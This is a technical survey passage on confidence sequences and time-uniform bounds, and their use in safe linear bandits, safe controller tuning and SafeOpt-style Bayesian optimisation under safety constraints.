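The engineers must choose ρ before they see the data. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows how to match it to a planned sample size. At α = 0.05 the multiplier of 1/√n is smallest when n is about 8.2ρ, so ρ = 10 suits about 80 measurements. Choosing too small a ρ widens the radius only slightly, since the multiplier rises from about 3.0 at the best sample size to 3.6 at a hundred times that size. If ρ is too large, the radius is much wider than necessary early on. With ρ = 1,000, it would be 0.82 at n = 100.

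Howard and colleagues prove that for sub-Gaussian noise, some processes cross an exact mixture bound with probability arbitrarily close to α. The bound therefore cannot be made tighter at some sample sizes without becoming looser at others.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees its stated coverage for each n separately. Howard and colleagues show that the stronger guarantee, coverage for all n simultaneously, is equivalent to coverage at any random time, whatever rule picks it. With this stronger guarantee, the engineers may stop measuring when the interval is short enough, when money runs out or right after an alarming result, and the final interval still has its stated coverage.

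Their "stitching" method improves on the union bound by splitting the risk over periods instead of steps. Each period ends when the sample has grown by a fixed factor, such as 2, and within it a straight-line bound covers all steps together. There are only about log n periods up to step n, so the price falls from log n to log log n, the order that the law of the iterated logarithm demands. For noise with variance proxy 1 the radius is

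1.7·√((log log(2n) + 0.72·log(10.4/α))/n).

The next table compares the multipliers of σ/√n at α = 0.05.

| Measurements n | One look | Union bound | Mixture, ρ = 10 | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.67 | 3.04 | 3.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 6.30 | 3.59 | 4.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 7.60 | 4.18 | 4.34 |

The stitched bound has the better asymptotic rate, but it becomes tighter than this mixture bound only at about five million measurements. Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures for most practical work because few experiments run for more than a hundred times their shortest useful length.

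These formulas still need an upper bound on the noise. For outcomes between known limits, Howard and colleagues also give an empirical-Bernstein sequence, which estimates the variance from the data as they arrive. Suppose an engineer records whether each run of a machine fails, and 1 per cent of runs do. If the engineer knows only that outcomes are 0 or 1, the stitched bound has to be computed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its radius after 10,000 runs is 0.021, about twice the failure rate. The empirical-Bernstein radius is about 0.006.

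Putting the estimated variance straight into the mixture formula is a shortcut that can fail. In 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each, it missed the true mean too often when the event had a probability of 1 per cent. A long stretch without the event makes the estimated variance almost zero, so the interval becomes far too narrow. The empirical-Bernstein sequence kept its error rate below 5 per cent, and its intervals were only slightly wider in large samples.

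If θ is constant, the learner can also keep the intersection of all its intervals so far. The intersection contains θ if every interval does, and it never grows, so the machine's ceiling would never fall. This is dangerous if θ drifts, because the intersection still includes bounds from old data. An empty intersection is a sign of drift, but the machine may already have exceeded its limit by then.

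### Regression with inputs the learner chooses

The mixture argument extends to several parameters and to inputs that depend on earlier outcomes. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, consider measurements y_t = x_tᵀθ + η_t, where θ has d entries and length at most S. Given the past, the noise η_t is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy R². The learner uses regularised least squares, which adds a penalty λ times the squared length of the estimate and so pulls it towards zero. The information matrix becomes

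V_n = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every n:

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV_n(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ R·√(2·log(det(V_n)^(1/2)/(λ^(d/2)δ))) + √λ·S.

The left side gives more weight to errors in directions where the learner has more data. The right side, written β_n, replaces the normal quantile in the regression margin, so the error in the predicted effect of an action x is at most β_n·√(xᵀV_n⁻¹x), simultaneously for all actions and steps.

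The first term of β_n covers the noise. R sets its scale, and δ is the error probability for the entire run. The ratio det(V_n)/λ^d compares the learner's current information with what the penalty alone provided at the start. This ratio is the product of the gains in all d directions, so its logarithm grows at most in proportion to d·log n. With one parameter and every input equal to 1, the noise term is exactly Robbins's mixture bound with λ in place of ρ.

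The second term, √λ·S, covers the bias from the pull towards zero. Writing out the estimate gives

θ̂ − θ = V_n⁻¹(η₁x₁ + … + η_nx_n) − λV_n⁻¹θ.

The last part is the bias term, which does not involve noise. Every eigenvalue of V_n is at least λ, so the bias term's V_n norm is at most √λ times the length of θ. A larger λ reduces the noise term and increases the bias term.

The proof, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, give in full, shows why the learner may choose its inputs freely. For a fixed vector s and R = 1, measurement t multiplies the supermartingale by

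exp(η_t·sᵀx_t − (sᵀx_t)²/2).

x_t is already known when the noise η_t occurs, so the mean of the factor given the past is at most 1, whether the learner chose x_t at random, by a fixed plan or based on earlier results. Averaging over a normal distribution for s then gives the determinant in the bound. V_n can remain random however large n gets, because the bound uses the observed V_n. The ordinary confidence interval requires V_n to become predictable as n grows. Otherwise, its error can be non-normal even in large samples.

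*Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the chi-square ellipsoid is not guaranteed to stay valid when checked at every step. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the confidence sets in several earlier papers on bandit problems failed to account for how later actions depend on earlier ones.

The same reasoning applies to the two tied arms. For an arm with 300 samples, the mixture bound with ρ = 10 has a multiplier of 3.12, while Han's limiting distribution requires 2.57 on the low side under Thompson sampling. The extra width keeps the mixture bound valid under every sampling rule, including for arms that are nearly tied.

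As a numerical example, take five parameters, 100 inputs of length 1 spread evenly over the five directions, R = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Every eigenvalue of V_n is then 21, and

β_n = √(2·(2.5·log 21 + log 20)) + 1 = 5.6.

The chi-square multiplier for five parameters is 3.33 and is valid for a single check of data collected according to a fixed plan. The older radius for adaptive data, due to Dani and colleagues, was about 190 in this setting. In a simulated bandit problem with two parameters, replacing the older radius with the new one greatly reduced regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also point out that the learner can wait to recompute its choice until det(V_n) has grown by a fixed factor, which happens only about log n times by step n. In their experiment, this used about 350 times less computation than recomputing after every measurement, with similar regret.

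To use the bound, the engineers must know R and S, or safe upper limits on them, and the model must really be linear. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives ellipsoids for regression from bounds that do not need the noise to have sub-Gaussian tails.

A time-uniform bound on θ does not cover the noise, which needs a separate margin. The safety filter of Farokhi and colleagues, which uses β_n for the model error, guarantees only that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If noise alone had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of pushing the state past the safety limit at each step, it would do so at least once in 92 per cent of 100-step runs. A guarantee for the whole run needs either bounded noise or a noise margin that also divides its risk among the steps.

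### Asymptotic confidence sequences

All the bounds so far require engineers to know a limit on the noise in advance. The central limit theorem requires only a finite variance, which the learner can estimate. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) extends this advantage to repeated checking. For independent measurements from one distribution, it requires a finite moment of some order above 2. Its main radius is Robbins's mixture radius multiplied by the sample standard deviation σ̂_n.

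The proof uses "strong approximation" theorems from the 1970s, which place the entire sequence of sums close to a sequence of sums of normal variables. The difference is small compared with the radius at all large n simultaneously, so a bound that holds for the normal sequence at every step nearly holds for the real one. The central limit theorem would be too weak here because it compares the average with a normal variable at one sample size, while the learner checks the bound at every sample size.

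Waudby-Smith and colleagues also extend the result to dependent data whose mean and variance change over time. The interval then covers the average of the conditional means so far. The accumulated variance must grow without limit, and the learner must be able to estimate it consistently, but it need not become predictable.

This radius is almost the same as the shortcut that failed in Howard and colleagues' simulations. Both findings are correct, because the asymptotic guarantee concerns large samples and the shortcut failed on a rare event, for which the normal approximation needs many samples to become accurate. A safe learner must also be safe in the early steps, so it has to start with enough data from the known safe action or use an exact bound until the approximation is good.

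Waudby-Smith and colleagues define an asymptotic confidence sequence as one whose width, divided by that of some exact confidence sequence with the same centre, tends to 1. But a learner could halve every interval up to the millionth measurement and still satisfy this definition. *Martingalized U-statistics-based sequential inference* (2026) notes that matching the width of an exact sequence from a fixed starting point does not by itself imply coverage at all times. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) gives an example in which coverage fails under the original definition, adds a condition that restores coverage, and extends the theory to dependent data.

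The alternative is to require coverage only after the learner has collected m measurements. The probability that all later intervals contain θ must then tend to at least 1 − α as m grows. This requirement means little unless the intervals are calibrated to m. With one fixed mixture bound, the probability that at least one later interval misses θ tends to zero as m grows, whatever the value of α, so even a sequence built for 50 per cent coverage would meet the 95 per cent requirement.

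Robbins had already worked out a suitable bound for normal data. For n ≥ m its radius is

σ·√((a² + log(n/m))/n),

where a is about 2.80 for α = 0.05. The multiplier of σ/√n is 2.80 at the first look and 3.52 when the sample has grown a hundredfold. With σ̂_n in place of σ, the same formula works approximately for other noise once m is large. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) proves a late-start guarantee for regression when measurements come in groups, such as several readings taken on the same day, and errors within a group may be correlated.

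### Bounds for a limited horizon

The law of the iterated logarithm rules out a fixed multiple of σ/√n only if the run never ends. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) uses such a multiple for sample sizes from m to Δm, with approximate coverage at every step in that range. The multiplier is a quantile of the maximum of |W(s)|/√s for s between 1 and Δ, where W is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a sum of normal errors.

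For Δ = 1, this gives the usual 1.96. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent multiplier is about 2.5 for Δ = 2, 2.8 for Δ = 10 and 3.1 for Δ = 100. A learner that first checks at 100 measurements and last checks at 10,000 can therefore use 3.1 throughout, while the mixture with ρ = 10 rises to 3.59 over the same range. Other versions of the method accept a wider interval early in exchange for a tighter one at the end.

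Mathis and Waudby-Smith tested the method in a simulated experiment with six arms, where how often each arm was sampled depended on earlier results. In one run, examined between rounds 500 and 1,500, the method's intervals for the two best arms separated at about round 800, while asymptotic confidence sequences did not separate them in that window. Coverage was close to 95 per cent for every arm, though slightly below it for some. In further simulations with strongly skewed data, the approximation became accurate at a starting size of around 100, and at a smaller size with more symmetric data.

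For dependent data, their theorem requires the average conditional variance to converge to a constant, which excludes some bandit algorithms. Anyone applying the theorem to a learner that chooses its inputs adaptively would have to check this condition, whereas the self-normalised bound does not require it.

The machine can keep running after the horizon ends. If θ is constant and the last interval contains it, that interval stays correct permanently, so the learner can stop updating and keep its final ceiling. It loses only the extra output that a smaller radius would have allowed.

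## Growing the permitted set from a known safe action

A learner can change its inputs as it goes if its confidence set stays valid at every step. Starting from a known safe action, it measures at permitted actions, updates the confidence set and recomputes which actions are permitted. For linear models, each pass through this safe-exploration loop is a short calculation.

Suppose an action is a vector x, its mean output is xᵀθ with θ unknown, and the limit is xᵀθ ≤ c. After n measurements, the permitted set consists of all x with

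xᵀθ̂ + β_n·√(xᵀV_n⁻¹x) ≤ c,

where β_n is the self-normalised radius for data the learner chooses as it goes. The shape of this set is easiest to see when the data are equally informative in every direction. The second term is then r times the length of x, for a single radius r. The boundary of the permitted set is a conic section with a focus at the zero action. While r is larger than the length of θ̂, the boundary is an ellipse. As r falls, the ellipse stretches away from the limit, then opens into one branch of a hyperbola, which flattens towards the straight line xᵀθ̂ = c.

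The table gives an example with two inputs, either of which may be negative. The limit is 10 and the estimated gains are 2 and 0.

| Radius r | First input raised alone | Second input changed alone | First input lowered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 1.67 | up to 2.5 | up to 5 |
| 1 | up to 3.33 | up to 10 | no limit |
| 0.25 | up to 4.44 | up to 40 | no limit |
| 0 (θ known) | up to 5 | no limit | no limit |

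Real data rarely cover all directions evenly. The permitted set then extends further in directions the learner has measured well, which can lead the learner to keep measuring the same ones.

### The margin at the starting action

The loop can begin only if the starting action leaves some room below the limit. Suppose the mean output at a safe action x₀ is m below the limit, and S is a known upper bound on the length of θ. Changing the action by a vector z changes the mean output by at most S times the length of z. Every step of length up to m/S is therefore safe, even before the learner takes any measurements. If m is zero, half of all possible steps would break the limit, and the learner cannot identify which ones.

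A small margin also slows learning, because short steps have small effects that are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, S = 2, m = 1, and the learner already knows the mean output at x₀. The longest safe step is then 0.5, and estimating the gain in the direction of that step with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 measurements. Reducing m to 0.5 increases this to 1,600.

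### A growing ball of safe actions

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) applies the loop to cooling Google's data centres. The nominal safe action is to run the fans and cooling water at high rates, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. The system is linear, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise, and the learner estimates A and B by least squares.

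Their radius ε bounds the size of the whole error matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For d state variables it is

ε = σ·√(d·q/(n·λ)),

where q is a chi-square quantile and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of V_n/n. With persistent excitation, ε falls as 1/√n. In their simulation, with five state variables and two inputs, a 95 per cent bound comes to 9.6σ/√(nλ).

Turning ε into a set of safe actions is harder than for the machine, because an action that is safe now can make a later violation unavoidable. Lu and colleagues give an example without noise in which the first state variable must stay at or below 1. Its next value is half its present value plus the second variable, and the second variable's next value is the controller's input. From (1/2, 0), an input of 1 leads to (1/4, 1), which is safe. One step later, the first variable is 9/8, above the limit,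 whatever the controller does.

The algorithm tests a whole ball of actions around the nominal action. The ball counts as safe if no sequence of actions from it can break the limit within a fixed number of steps, under any stable model within ε of the estimate. A search program looks for a violation by adjusting the model and the actions in turn to push the state as high as possible. If it finds none, the algorithm doubles the radius. Once a violation appears, the algorithm narrows in on the largest radius that passes.

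This search can miss a violation, so passing the test does not prove safety. Lu and colleagues also derived a bound that needs no search, but expected it to be too conservative to be useful. The algorithm also has a statistical gap, because it uses a chi-square quantile even though it recomputes ε after every batch of data and draws its inputs from balls that depend on earlier batches.

The simulations used a modified model of one fan and water-coil unit, with 20-step trajectories, 30-second steps and a limit on the expected value of one state variable. In the first experiment, the estimate was exactly right and only ε varied. When the relative error bound was above 2.15 per cent, only the nominal action was permitted. Below that, the ball around the nominal action grew as ε decreased, and it grew fastest as ε approached zero. The one-input machine's ceiling, c/(θ̂ + r), also rises fastest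 as r approaches zero.

The second experiment compared exploration in a single ball with exploration in up to 14 overlapping balls, each new one centred on the surface of an earlier one. After 20,000 measurements, the error bound ε was 0.0305 with one ball and 0.0224 with several. Since n and σ were the same, the formula implies that the data from several balls held about 85 per cent more information in the least-explored direction. The actual errors were 0.0075 and 0.0045, about a quarter and a fifth of their bounds, so the permitted balls were probably much smaller than they needed to be. Collecting this much data on one unit would take almost seven days, though a data centre could spread the work over many units.

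### Safe-LUCB and the safety gap

Lu and colleagues wanted an accurate model and did not count the performance lost during exploration. Bandit researchers also measure regret, which here is the reward lost relative to always playing the best safe action.

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, enters its second phase after T′ rounds of random play in its small starting set. It then computes each permitted action's lowest possible loss over all plausible parameter vectors, and plays the action for which this value is smallest. This kind of optimism is standard in bandit algorithms, and it normally guarantees that the chosen action's optimistic loss is no higher than the true loss of the optimal action. Here the guarantee can fail because the optimal action may lie outside the permitted set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting regret the "regret of safety".

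The required length of the first phase depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the limit and the constrained quantity at the best safe action. If Δ is positive, the algorithm can choose the best safe action once that action's margin for error fits within the gap. The margin shrinks as 1/√T′, so the first phase needs about 1/Δ² rounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors. After that, the algorithm behaves as it would without a safety limit, and its total regret over T rounds is of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors.

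If Δ = 0, the optimum lies exactly on the limit, and no finite amount of data is guaranteed to bring it inside the permitted set. Each round of the second phase can then lose on the order of 1/√T′. The total loss is about T′ from the first phase plus T/√T′ from the second, and the two balance at T′ = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, regret is then on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

When output is valuable, the limit usually binds at the optimum, as it does for the one-input machine. The better rate therefore applies mainly where the limit hardly matters, and the learner must also know Δ or a lower bound on it. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates Δ during the first phase and stops exploring once the estimate allows. It did better in simulation when Δ was positive, but they don't prove a better rate for it.

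### Mixing a baseline with random exploration

SEGE, the algorithm of Khezeli and Bitar, can return to exploration at any time. The learner knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀, which is above the safety threshold b. The difference b₀ − b is a budget for exploration. In an exploration round the learner plays

(1 − ρ)·(safe action) + ρ·(random action).

If no two actions are more than D apart and θ has length at most S, this mixture lowers the expected reward by at most ρSD, so any ρ up to (b₀ − b)/(SD) is safe. The safe action is the baseline at first, and becomes the action with the highest lower confidence bound once that bound reaches b₀.

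SEGE plays the greedy action, which is the best one if the current estimate is correct, only when the action's lower confidence bound is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least a constant times √t. Otherwise it explores. The eigenvalue condition keeps the learner from settling on one action too early. Each exploration round adds a fixed amount of information in every direction on average, so about √T exploration rounds are enough to meet this condition.

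The greedy rounds also add little regret under Khezeli and Bitar's assumption that the available actions form an ellipsoid. On a curved boundary, the reward lost to a small error in direction is roughly proportional to the square of the error. On a disc, for example, an error of 0.1 radians loses about half a per cent of the reward that depends on direction. The squared error of the estimate is at most of order log t/√t, so the regret from these rounds is at most of order √T·log T over T rounds.

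In their simulation the actions form a disc of radius 1, S is 1, b₀ is 2.24 and b is 80 per cent of b₀, so ρ can be at most 0.224. The best action is worth 2.40. While the learner still mixes with the baseline, an exploration round is worth 2.05 on average, so it falls short of the best action by more than twice as much as a baseline round does. With the settings used, a rough calculation gives 2,000 exploration rounds among the first 10,000. Halving ρ would quadruple the number of exploration rounds needed for the same information, to about 8,000.

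In 250 runs, SEGE's expected reward never fell below the threshold. An earlier algorithm that limits only the cumulative loss fell below it early on, although its regret grew more slowly at first.

SEGE avoids the extra regret that a binding safety limit can cause, mainly because of the problem it addresses rather than its algorithm. The limit sets a minimum for the same reward that SEGE tries to maximise, and the best action always meets this minimum because it is at least as good as the baseline. If the limit applied to a separate quantity, such as temperature or toxicity, the action with the highest reward might violate it.

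### Scaling back an optimistic choice

A cautious learner can get stuck even with a good algorithm for choosing among permitted actions. Suppose a machine has two inputs, A and B, and uses one at a time. A unit of A is worth 1 and a unit of B is worth 1.3. Each unit raises an output by 2, and the output must not exceed 10, so the best choice is 5 units of B, worth 6.5. The learner's estimates are correct, but it allows for an error of 0.1 per unit of A and 1 per unit of B.

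The learner may use up to 10/2.1 = 4.76 units of A, worth 4.76, or 10/3 = 3.33 units of B, worth 4.33. If it picks the option worth more, it will run A. Further runs of A reduce the margin for A but provide no information about B, so the learner never switches to B.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this by choosing an action's direction first and its size second. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those that would be safe for at least one plausible parameter. It then shrinks this action towards zero until it is safe for every plausible parameter. In the example, the most favourable plausible gain for B is 1, so the optimistic choice is 10 units of B. The learner scales this back to 3.33 units and runs B.

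That round yields 0.43 less than running A would have, but it reduces the margin for B. If the margin is three standard errors and the noise has standard deviation 1, a single run at 3.33 units lowers the margin from 1 to 0.67. If the estimate stays the same, the permitted amount of B rises to 3.75 units, which yields 4.87. B is then the better choice even for a learner that considers only permitted actions.

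The action never has to shrink by much once the uncertainty about it is small. Let w be the margin for error of the optimistic action x. Since x is safe for some plausible parameter, its estimated output xᵀθ̂ is at most c + w. Multiplying x by a factor γ multiplies both the estimate and the margin by γ, so the scaled action passes the test if γ(c + 2w) ≤ c. The algorithm can therefore always use

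γ = c/(c + 2w)

or more. In the example w is 10, which gives the factor of one third from 10 to 3.33. With w = 0.5, the learner keeps at least 91 per cent of the optimistic action.

Each round's loss is thus at most proportional to w/c, where w is the learner's uncertainty about the action it was considering. This uncertainty cannot stay large, because playing even the shrunken action reduces it. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the total. For actions of length at most 1 and a penalty λ = 1, the values of √(xᵀV⁻¹x) over T rounds sum to at most √(2dT·log(1 + T/d)), whatever order the learner plays the actions in. With two parameters and 10,000 rounds, the average is at most about 0.058 per round. Multiplying the bound on the sum by the confidence radius and dividing by c gives Hutchinson and colleagues' regret bound, which is of order (d/c)√T up to logarithms and does not assume that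 the optimum is away from the limit.

An earlier method restores optimism by choosing only permitted actions but exaggerating the possible reward of uncertain ones. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) widen the confidence set for the reward by a factor of 1 + 2/m, where m is the margin at the starting action and all mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The factor is 5 for a margin of 0.5 and 21 for a margin of 0.1. It is fixed in advance for the worst case, while the scaling factor γ adapts to the data. In simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, scaling back gave lower average regret than a fixed-factor method when the limit c was large. When c was small, the averages were similar and the fixed-factor method varied less between runs.

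*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) makes scaling back practical to compute. Finding the exact optimistic action is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The paper's algorithm, S-COLTS, instead adds random noise to the estimates and finds the best action for the perturbed values, which takes only a linear program if linear inequalities define the available actions. The same random vector raises the estimated reward and lowers every estimated cost, so there is a constant chance that the true optimum looks both allowed and attractive. Separate noise for each constraint would give each one its own chance of ruling out the optimum.

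S-COLTS then mixes the chosen action with the known safe action, which need not be zero. If m is the margin at the safe action and M bounds the error for the chosen action, the chosen action gets a weight of at least roughly m/(m + M) in the mixture. The learner doesn't need to know m in advance, because it first repeats the safe action until it has estimated m to within a factor of two. This takes on the order of 1/m² rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

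Scaling back works only if the actions in between are available, as they are for a dose or a fan speed but not for a choice between two fixed settings. Pacchiano and colleagues instead allow random mixtures and limit only the mixture's average cost. If the threshold is 0.5 and two settings have mean costs of 0.2 and 0.8, this rule allows a fair coin toss between them, although about half the rounds would use the setting with a mean cost above the threshold.

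### Guarantees and regret compared

The next table leaves out logarithmic factors. In the last row, g is the reward gap between the safe action and the optimum.

| Method | Needed at the start | What stays within the limit | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe ball, Lu and colleagues | Nominal action with a small safe ball around it | Expected state over a trajectory, if the search misses no violation | Not studied |
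| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | Bound on the length of the parameter vector | Mean constraint in every round, with probability 1 − δ | √T if the safety gap is positive and known, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| SEGE, Khezeli and Bitar | Baseline with reward above the threshold | Expected reward in round t, with probability 1 − δ_t | √T |
| Scaling back, Hutchinson and colleagues | Zero action, limit c > 0, bounds on parameter lengths | Mean constraint in every round, with probability 1 − δ | (d/c)·√T |
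| Scaling back, Gangrade and Saligrama | Safe action with a positive margin m | Mean constraint in every round, with probability 1 − δ | (1 + g/m)·√(d³T) |

SEGE's guarantee applies to each round separately, so Khezeli and Bitar split the risk across the rounds of their simulation to cover the whole run. The extra √d in the last row comes from making the computation efficient, and it appears in all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits.

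According to Gangrade and Saligrama, no algorithm can keep both its regret and its total constraint violation below order √T. An algorithm that never breaks the limit must therefore have regret of at least that order. The methods in the last two rows reach this rate in T even when the limit binds, unlike Safe-LUCB. The learner in those methods also receives a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity, whereas Safe-LUCB must infer it from the loss. Amani and colleagues left open whether the T^(2/3) rate can be improved in their setting.

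All of the bandit guarantees in the table concern mean values. *Safety by Design* (2026), which is not in the table, requires the cost that actually occurs in each round to stay below the limit with high probability. In its model, the size of the action affects both the mean cost and the size of the fluctuations. The zero action has no cost and is always safe, so the learner needs no other starting point.

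### Can caution stop a learner from learning?

Safe actions may reveal too little for the permitted set to grow. The two-input machine shows that this can happen, and Amani and colleagues saw it in a simulation, where Safe-LUCB had much higher regret without its first phase. For linear bandits, the proofs show that the permitted set keeps growing where it matters for reward, either because random exploration reaches every direction or because optimism sends the learner towards uncertain actions that might be good.

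Learning can still be very slow. The bound for S-COLTS includes a term of order g/m² that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a proof by Pacchiano and colleagues that such a term is unavoidable. If the safe action is far from the best one and its margin is 1 per cent of the scale, this term is of order 10,000 rounds' worth of reward.

The proofs also rely on the limit applying afresh in each round of a bandit problem, which lets the learner repeat a safe experiment any number of times. Many physical systems lack this feature. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies systems in which experiments use up a margin that does not recover.

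His simplest example is a device that may be healthy or worn. A command u between 0 and 1 earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of a fixed thermal headroom d₀, where θ is zero for a healthy device and positive for a worn one. After each command, the controller measures θu plus noise. Take θ = 1 for the worn device, d₀ = 10 and noise with standard deviation 1. Until the controller is confident that the device is healthy, the squares of its commands must add up to no more than 10. Over 1,000 rounds, it can play 0.1 each time and earn 100, whereas playing 1 each time on a healthy device would earn 1,000.

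The same budget limits what the controller can learn, because the evidence that separates the two cases, measured as a KL divergence, also depends on the sum of the squared commands. This evidence can never exceed θd₀/(2σ²) = 5, however long the controller waits. Smaller commands use up the budget more slowly but provide proportionally less evidence. A command that exceeded the budget would be informative, but the controller would see the result too late to justify sending it.

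Suppose the total risk of damaging a worn device over T rounds must be at most 1/T². The controller then needs evidence of about 2·log T to act reliably on the belief that the device is healthy, which is 13.8 for 1,000 rounds and 27.6 for a million. Only 5 is available. By Saligrama's inequality, the controller can therefore exceed the budget in at most about 41 per cent of runs over 1,000 rounds and 20 per cent over a million, even on a healthy device. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and Saligrama proves that this holds for every controller that meets the safety requirement.

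The result is consistent with the √T rates because the bandit algorithms always have another safe experiment available. Saligrama recovers nearly the same rate, √(T·log T), for systems in which a safe experiment is informative and returns the system to a state from which the controller can repeat it. His example is a controller that has to learn how well a vehicle's brakes work, where braking as hard as possible is both the safest and the most informative action.

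## Safe exploration of an unknown smooth function

Engineers tuning a controller seldom have a linear model of how its settings affect safety. They can run the robot for a few seconds at one setting and measure how close it came to a limit, but often they know in advance only that similar settings give similar results. The learner then needs an interval at every setting a for f(a), an unknown function that measures safety. A setting is safe if f(a) is at least a threshold h.

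### Intervals from Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of settings are jointly normal. The covariance between the values at two settings is given by a kernel, for example the squared exponential kernel

k(a, a′) = exp(−|a − a′|²/(2ℓ²)).

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the values at two settings become unrelated as the distance between them grows.

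Gaussian-process regression updates this distribution with data. Suppose n tests gave the results y, with noise of variance s². Let K_n be the matrix of covariances between the tested settings, and k_n(a) the vector of covariances between a and each of them. The estimate at a and its variance are then

μ_n(a) = k_n(a)ᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹y,

σ_n(a)² = k(a, a) − k_n(a)ᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹k_n(a).

The learner uses the interval μ_n(a) ± β_n·σ_n(a), where the multiplier β_n takes the place of the normal quantile.

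If all n tests are at one setting a₀, σ_n(a₀) is s/√(n + s²), which is almost the ordinary standard error, s/√n. At another setting, whose value has correlation ρ with the value at a₀, the variance is 1 − ρ²n/(n + s²), which never falls below 1 − ρ². With s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, increasing the number of tests from 25 to 400 reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.025 at a₀, but only from 0.445 to 0.436 at the other setting. The permitted set therefore soon stops growing unless the learner moves its tests outward.

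### How SafeOpt picks a test

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) explores outward from a known safe setting. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model guides each test of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. The original algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to problems where the reward and the safety measures are separate functions.

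Let l_n(a) and u_n(a) be the lower and upper ends of the interval at a, after intersecting it with all earlier intervals there. Before each test, the algorithm computes three sets:

- The safe set contains each setting a′ for which some setting a, already known to be safe, satisfies l_n(a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ h.
- The potential maximisers are the safe settings that could still turn out to have the highest reward, because their upper bound on reward is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
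- The potential expanders are the safe settings that would make the safe set larger if f turned out to equal its upper bound u_n(a) there.

The algorithm then tests the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval. Suppose h = 0, L = 1 and the interval at setting 2 runs from 0.5 to 1.2. The lower end shows that settings up to 2.5 are safe. If the true value were 1.2, settings up to 3.2 would be safe too, so setting 2 is a potential expander.

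SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one, so its optimality guarantee covers only settings it can reach through safe tests. While the safe set stays the same, the width of the widest interval among the candidates is at most a constant times β_n·√(γ_n/n), where γ_n is the most information that n tests could provide about f. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_n grows only as a power of log n, so this bound shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

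Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to tune two gains of a position controller on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. Each test measured the drone's response to a one-metre move over five seconds. The safety limit ruled out controllers that did much worse than the initial one, which was stable but performed poorly. The range of settings deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. The researchers set β_n = 2 and did not use the Lipschitz constant, so a setting counted as safe if its own confidence interval lay above the threshold. They also fixed the length scale beforehand, because fitting it to data the algorithm has selected can produce intervals that miss the true function. In 30 tests, the algorithm never tried an unsafe setting, and it found a controller with a smooth, fast response.

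Tests with a second controller showed that the choice of safety measure matters as much as the confidence interval. When the only safety limit was on tracking error, the algorithm moved towards aggressive settings that amplified sensor noise, and the quadrotor crashed. After the researchers added a limit on angular velocity, the algorithm stayed within the constraints.

### What a valid multiplier contains

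Suppose for a moment that there is no noise. The estimate μ_n(a) is then a weighted sum of the true values at the tested settings a_i, with weights w_i. The kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which the value f(a) is the inner product of f with the function k(·, a). The error of the estimate is therefore also an inner product:

f(a) − μ_n(a) = ⟨f, k(·, a) − Σ w_i k(·, a_i)⟩.

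The second function in the brackets has norm σ_n(a), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error is at most ‖f‖·σ_n(a). The error equals this bound for some functions, so a guarantee for every function with norm up to B must multiply σ_n(a) by at least B.

The norm measures how large and how irregular a function is. With the squared exponential kernel, a function with one bump of height 3 in the shape of the kernel has norm 3, and a function with two such bumps far apart has norm 4.2.

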